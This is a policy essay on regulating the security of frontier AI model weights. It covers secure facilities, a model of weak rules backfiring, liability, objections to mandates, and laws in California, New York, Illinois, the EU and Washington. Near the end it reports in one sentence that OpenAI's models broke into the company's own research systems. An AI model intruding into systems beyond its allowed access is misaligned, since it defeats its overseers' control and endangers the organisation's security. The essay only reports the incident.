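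Developers might not use even a free facility. A developer that would lose only $100 million from a secret theft would gain $40 million from moving its model there. If delay costs it $300 million a month, a four-day delay would cancel that gain. The government would then need to require developers to move their models or pay them to do so. Building secure facilities and requiring developers to use them are therefore complements. A government that only built the facilities could spend tens of billions of dollars on protection that few developers chose to use.

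### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Rules can also make a product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist can then add more. A safer final product earns more revenue, which the two companies share.

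Suppose two companies share a product's revenue equally, the revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the product reaches 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway and still makes a tiny profit. The developer's earnings rise to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the required level. A lower requirement has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on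 it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of their model, some weak requirement of this kind reduces safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Requirements for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without any rule. They could not rely on a private promise instead, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the promised 0.5. Companies may therefore have honest reasons to ask for regulation that binds them.

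The weak rule backfires because one company can leave its work to another. A security standard for frontier developers would not have this effect, but a standard for their customers might. If a government required hospitals and banks to test models for backdoors but required nothing of developers, the developers might do less testing. A rule for the cloud companies that store the weights would be less likely to backfire, because a cloud company cannot protect a copy that the developer keeps elsewhere, and the developer gains more from guarding that copy once the cloud copy is safe.

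A standard for developers could still reduce security if obeying it protected them from lawsuits. Suppose a thief has to get past two layers of defence, and the first fails half the time. The developer decides how much to spend on the second layer, and the first $100 million it spends halves that layer's chance of failure. A theft would cost the developer $4 billion in lost business and $4 billion in damages. It then spends about $530 million on the second layer, and the overall risk of theft is 7.9 percent.

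A regulator now requires a better first layer, which fails only 40 percent of the time. If the developer still has to pay damages after a theft, the overall risk falls to 7.1 percent. But if compliance frees the developer from damages, it cuts spending on the second layer to $300 million, and the risk rises to 10 percent. Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits concerns misuse by customers. If a legislature extended that protection to theft, the law could leave weights less secure than before unless the certificate covered all the important defences.

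### Objections to a mandate

Security rules can keep small companies out of a market. Many American businesses with fewer than 50 employees say that the rules for handling defence information are a serious barrier to government work, because they have no security team and cannot spread the cost over many contracts. The usual reply is that only the largest developers should face the strictest requirements. A company that spends billions on computing can afford auditors, and a start-up that trains small models has little that a foreign state would want to steal.

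RAND's example does not follow this advice closely enough. Even developers in its lowest tier would have to register their models and meet the basic prescribed measures, which Mitch and colleagues suggest setting at about SL3. That is far too much for a small company whose models have free equivalents. Tiers based on computation can also leave some capable models out of the top tier, because a company that distils a leading model can get some of its abilities with much less computation. A duty to keep weights secret makes no sense for a developer that publishes them. A strict rule could even encourage developers to publish their weights to avoid the cost of security, unless the law dealt with open-weight models separately.

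Many American officials worry more about losing ground to China. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers warn that heavy rules based on speculative risks could hold back American companies but not foreign ones. They cite Europe as a warning. European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of the world's notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024, and in surveys, European technology companies blame regulation for part of their difficulties.

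The European figures are poor evidence about the effects of a security standard. The laws that Egan and colleagues criticise cover privacy, online platforms and the use of AI throughout the economy. Most duties in the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect in 2024. Europe also had less money to invest, and many of its researchers left for better-paid American jobs. A rule to protect the weights of a few leading models would affect far fewer companies and decisions than these laws do.

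The objection also leaves out the effect of theft on a national lead. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Cutting the risk of theft from 50 percent to 10 percent would then preserve 1.6 months of the lead on average, so a government that cared only about the lead should accept a single delay of up to seven weeks in exchange. But if security slowed all research by 10 percent, and each model took six months to build, the delays would add up to more than seven weeks by the third model. The objection is therefore weak against light measures, but it could be decisive against the measures at SL5 unless developers find ways to make them less disruptive.

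Egan and colleagues add that good regulation can help an industry grow. Early American airlines wanted federal safety rules because passengers were afraid to fly, and in 1921 Herbert Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by government". By contrast, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. A public disaster involving a stolen model could likewise lead to much harsher rules than a standard adopted in advance. The comparison with aviation is weaker because passengers wanted safe aircraft for their own protection, whereas most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

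Standards can also lead organisations to treat security as paperwork. *Compliance Cautions* (2020) examined three American standards, including those for federal tax records and card payments, and looked for weaknesses that could remain in an organisation that followed every rule. It warns that organisations often mistake a high audit score for strong security.

Rules that specify a result instead of a method leave the developer free to fix its actual weaknesses. But the regulator must then judge whether the developer has achieved that result, which is difficult when the goal is to keep out every foreign state. Test attacks are the best available check, but passing them proves little. If an expert team has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a system in each test, the system will still survive four tests in a row about 41 percent of the time. A sensible standard would combine a short list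 of basic measures with frequent test attacks, and would require the regulator to revise the list on a fixed schedule.

A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. The risk is considerable in AI because the leading developers understand the technology best and may later hire the regulator's staff. They could support expensive rules that they already meet and new competitors cannot afford, or weak rules that give them official approval. Public consultation and protection for whistleblowers would make capture harder. Tests by government hackers would help more, since a developer cannot dispute that its security failed if the hackers have copied its files. An industry body would be even more exposed to capture, because its members would write the rules, choose the auditors and decide whom to punish.

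The opposite worry is that the state will gain too much power over the companies. A regulator that can halt training could use a security rule to punish a developer for its politics or to favour a competitor. Inspectors and government hackers would see trade secrets, and background checks could exclude foreign researchers or flag innocent people. Mitch and colleagues expect some developers to resist government testing for fear of exposing weaknesses that invite further regulation. In June 2026, a government directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers, which shows that a national security decision can have a large and sudden effect on a company.

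Legal limits can reduce this danger. RAND's example gives major decisions to a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and it normally allows a developer 30 to 90 days to correct a fault before penalties begin. A law could also let developers appeal to a court and forbid testers to pass on anything unrelated to security. Such safeguards are easier to write for an inspector who visits a company than for a government that owns the building where the weights are kept. Nevo's full-scale data centres would give the state physical control over the most capable models, and if several developers shared a centre, one intrusion could expose them all.

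## What governments require now

No US federal law requires developers to protect frontier models to a set standard. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address the security of model weights, as has the European Union, whose law applies to every company selling a frontier model there. Some of these laws directly require developers to protect the weights. Others require a developer to publish a security plan and follow it, but let the developer choose the level of protection, so a company can write a plan that disregards other people's losses.

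### Laws that require a plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights" (most naturally read as weights the developer has not published) against unauthorised modification or transfer. This covers tampering and theft by employees or intruders. But the law does not distinguish between amateur attackers and foreign intelligence services, so a developer could comply with a plan aimed only at SL2 if it described the plan accurately and carried it out.

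New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that largely replaced its wording with California's. The table compares both laws with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with that Act.

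| Measure | Security duty | Who is covered | Attackers named | Enforcer and highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for securing weights | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Internal or external parties" | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
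| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | An "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | None in the duty itself | European Commission; 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |
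| EU code of practice | Name the attackers to defend against, then protect the model accordingly | Developers that sign | Outsiders other than states, insiders, and any others the developer expects | The Commission's AI Office; no penalty of its own | Published in July 2025 |

A published plan mainly corrects a lack of information. It lets customers and investors compare developers' promises, and lets developers see what their rivals say they are doing. The law also punishes developers that break their own plans, which makes the promises more credible. This could help companies that would secure their models if they trusted their rivals to do the same.

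Punishing developers for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, though it gave other reasons and nothing shows that the law played a part. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere. One such choice is how vague a plan the attorney general will accept.

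SB 53 gives developers little reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. In the earlier example, a developer saved $1.4 billion by not building the isolated network. The highest penalty for one violation is $1 million, and not building the network would be a violation only if the developer had promised it in its plan.

The law's rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if someone steals or alters its weights, but only when this results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied a model and quietly used it for espionage, the developer would not have to report the theft, even if it discovered it the next morning.

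War on the Rocks (2025), a defence policy journal, published the broader objection that disclosure rules suit ordinary commercial products, while AI companies resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories that rival intelligence services are already targeting. This is a fair criticism of relying on SB 53 to protect against attacks by foreign states, but a less persuasive argument against disclosure, which costs little and can make any stronger rule easier to enforce.

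### Laws that require protection

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Nee writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the act requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access to weights. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

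A duty to adopt safeguards is harder to satisfy with a weak plan than a duty to describe them. It directly addresses developers' disregard for outsiders' losses, and it can also slow a race if every leading developer has to comply. But Nee specifies what developers have to prevent without specifying which attackers they have to stop. Developers at SL2 and SL4 have both adopted safeguards against theft, at very different cost.

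The EU's requirement of an "adequate" level raises the same question, which the code of practice only partly resolves. Each developer that signs sets its own security goal, which must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. A March 2025 draft included a benchmark equivalent to RAND's SL3. The final code dropped this benchmark, although the attackers it lists are roughly those of SL3. A developer can leave out foreign states by deciding that it doesn't expect them to attack, but a leading American company would struggle to defend that decision in 2026.

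The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable for theft but not for tampering, since the existence of a better free model does not protect people who depend on an altered copy of the exempt one.

European fines are large enough to matter. But a fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover would exceed the $1.4 billion saved by declining the isolated network only if the company's turnover were above about $47 billion, and that assumes the Commission is certain to detect the violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which may be the greater threat. Developers that sign the code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt.

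Two features limit what the Act can do about the most serious thefts. It generally applies to models placed on the European market, so a model used only for research inside an American company may fall outside it. Also, most of the data centres that hold frontier weights are in the United States. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, but it cannot send inspectors to those data centres.

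The Act applies to Chinese as well as American companies that sell in Europe, which answers the complaint that regulation binds only a country's own companies. The security benefit is small, however, because the leading Chinese developers publish most of their weights and so have no need to guard them.

### Washington's controls on access and release

American federal policy has focused on who receives a model. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that placed model weights under export controls for the first time. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. It also set security conditions for storing the weights overseas. Most of the duties were to begin on May 15, but on May 13 the Trump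 administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

An export control punishes a company for sending weights abroad without permission. This gives the company some reason to be careful, but thieves will ignore a licensing requirement, and the rule did not require companies to improve security at their American sites. Its conditions for storing weights abroad came closer to a mandatory standard. They might have shown how such a standard works in practice, but they did not last long enough for anyone to follow them.

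Trump's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) deals with what models can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains its main mechanism. Security agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to these models up to 30 days before the developers share them with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

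The same official therefore sets the standard and judges who meets it, and nobody outside the government can check for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests publishing the criteria for trusted partners and bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money.

The White House finished the framework for this testing in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models it covers. A columnist at Semafor acknowledges that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety in secret, but thinks the more likely explanation for the secrecy is that the science of testing models is too young for there to be much to hide.

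One of the main benefits a rule could have is to assure each developer that its rivals face the same costly delay, which makes it more willing to accept the delay itself. Secrecy weakens that assurance. If each company negotiates privately with the government, none can be sure what the others have agreed to, so each still fears falling behind.

Testing before release also does not protect a model from theft, and could make a theft more valuable to the thief. In an earlier example, a thief who stole a model on the day it was finished gained a lead of seven months over open-weight developers. If the government's review delays release by another month, that lead grows to eight. The review adds no delay if it runs alongside the company's own tests. But the longer a government keeps dangerous models off the market, the more reason it has to ask how well the developer protects them in the meantime.

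Developers get some government help with protection. The NSA says it works with them against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", as Lotz (2026) reports in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. Research institutes have asked for more. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, to help detect intruders. It also recommends a small pilot to find out what advanced protection for a running model would cost. CSET's *Beyond corporate promises* recommends that the NSA and CAISI explore how to make the highest levels of security achievable for companies, but notes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share.

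All of this corrects companies' mistakes about the danger and gives them abilities they could not develop alone. But a developer in a voluntary programme can still decline advice that is expensive to follow and mostly benefits other people.

The White House added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective if companies work with the government and others. Outside auditors would make effective self-regulation more plausible, particularly if they examined security as well as the models' behaviour.

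### The request to pause code-breaking research

On December 6, 2026, Axios reported a more direct intervention: the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause mathematical research that could help break encryption (article reposted on LessWrong by interstice, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress on this research than expected. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Axios could not establish whether all three paused the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption itself.

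Axios also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the NSA's part in this to "a secret regulatory regime". Two days later the NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said that its work with the companies defends them against foreign spies and lets them develop at full speed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause in cryptography research. The NSA's denial is compatible with Axios's account, since a government could hold back one line of research without thinking that it was slowing technology in general.

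If the account is right, officials thought it safer to pause some research than to let it continue under the companies' existing security. A pause and better security can partly substitute for each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line of research is worth $10 billion to society, theft of the results would cost $30 billion, and the chance of theft is 50 percent. Continuing would then lose $5 billion on average, so a pause would be better. If stronger security cut the chance of theft to 10 percent, continuing would gain $7 billion on average before the cost of that security, so society should be willing to pay up to that much for it instead of pausing.

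A rule about weights would also leave other valuable secrets unprotected. The secret in this case was a mathematical method, which California's requirement does not cover.

### Proposals in Washington

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in Congress in early December: a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three members of the House, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The bills' effect on theft depends on whether the regulator would also set security standards, because blocking a release does nothing about a copy already stolen.

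None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier Senate draft would have overridden them and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should replace state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, took the opposite side in a letter to the Senate that many other organisations signed, asking for binding standards set by the government instead of companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

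A developer protects the same model weights for customers in all fifty states, so different state rules would add paperwork without much extra protection. But a strict rule in one state would also protect everyone in the others, and a weaker federal law that replaced it would remove that protection.

*Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes a framework from October that combines mandatory safety standards with continuous independent testing. Continuous testing suits security better than a one-time certificate because a new attacking model can weaken a developer's defences within a day, as happened at OpenAI in July.

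Other proposals rely on powers the president can use without Congress. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The externality supports that view, since much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company. A president can act quickly through intelligence agencies, government contracts and export controls, but new fines or a general duty to reach SL4 would usually need an act of Congress. A successor can also undo an executive order as easily as the Trump administration undid the export rule.

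*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a more complete system. The policy paper names no author or organisation, so readers cannot tell whose interests it might serve. NIST, the federal standards institute, would work with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI. The levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards.

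Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power stations. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft and misuse. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

This would correct developers' disregard for outsiders' losses, because the required protection would depend on the harm a model could do rather than on what its developer would lose. It would also bind competitors equally. On-site examiners could notice a slow decline in security that an annual audit would miss. The timetable is the weak point, because it gives the agencies six months to publish the levels and a plan for carrying them out. RAND's specialists could not agree on what SL4 and SL5 require, so a scale written that quickly would probably be reliable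 only for the lower levels at first.

The paper also recommends tougher liability for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work. It notes that legal protections written for makers of conventional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail. Under its proposal, companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability and penalties. This would give the developer of a military model a reason it now lacks to act on warnings of a backdoor. Unless the examiners searched for backdoors themselves, it could also discourage developers from looking, because a company can't be penalized for concealing a backdoor it never found.

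### Why a company might ask for rules

Developers have repeatedly asked for regulation in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on October 21, calls on governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, services that host models, businesses that offer them and people who use them. OpenAI bases this partly on the Hugging Face incident, in which its models also broke into its own research systems. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five elements for AI legislation in a November essay, according to *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026). Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that includes government tests of frontier models and checks on cloud companies' customers, according to *Microsoft Urges Congress to Pass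 AI Safety Legislation in Early 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026).

The charitable explanation is that companies may want a rule that binds all of them because, as in the two-developer race, any company that acted alone would be at a disadvantage. Anthropic's position on SL4 is consistent with this. Developers may also want help that only a state can give. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in cyber and weapons defence, and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate.

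Companies may also ask for rules because the rules can protect them. If compliance costs $200 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a competitor with $500 million spends 40 percent. California's $500 million revenue threshold limits this effect by exempting smaller companies, but a federal law might set a different threshold. A broad security duty can also shift costs to others. If hosts and users share responsibility for security, a developer may find it easier to blame someone else after a breach.

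The details of the proposals give some support to the second reading. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's federal framework specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and independent assessors the system would depend on. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. A single regulator is easier for developers to deal with and to influence.

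These choices also have innocent explanations. A provision overriding state laws takes a sentence or two to draft, while nobody yet knows how to measure protection against a capable nation-state. Microsoft runs one of the largest clouds, so its proposal would place duties on Microsoft itself. Customer checks could also make a stolen model less useful to a criminal who has to rent computers to run it, which would mostly benefit the public.

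The same company can have both motives, and both are often reasons to support the same bill, but they favor different provisions once the bill becomes specific. A developer that wants coordination benefits if the bill states the required level of security and has every competitor inspected, because otherwise it cannot know whether its rivals are bearing the same cost. If a developer mainly wants shelter from state laws, lawsuits or new competitors, it does better with a vague standard that it already meets.
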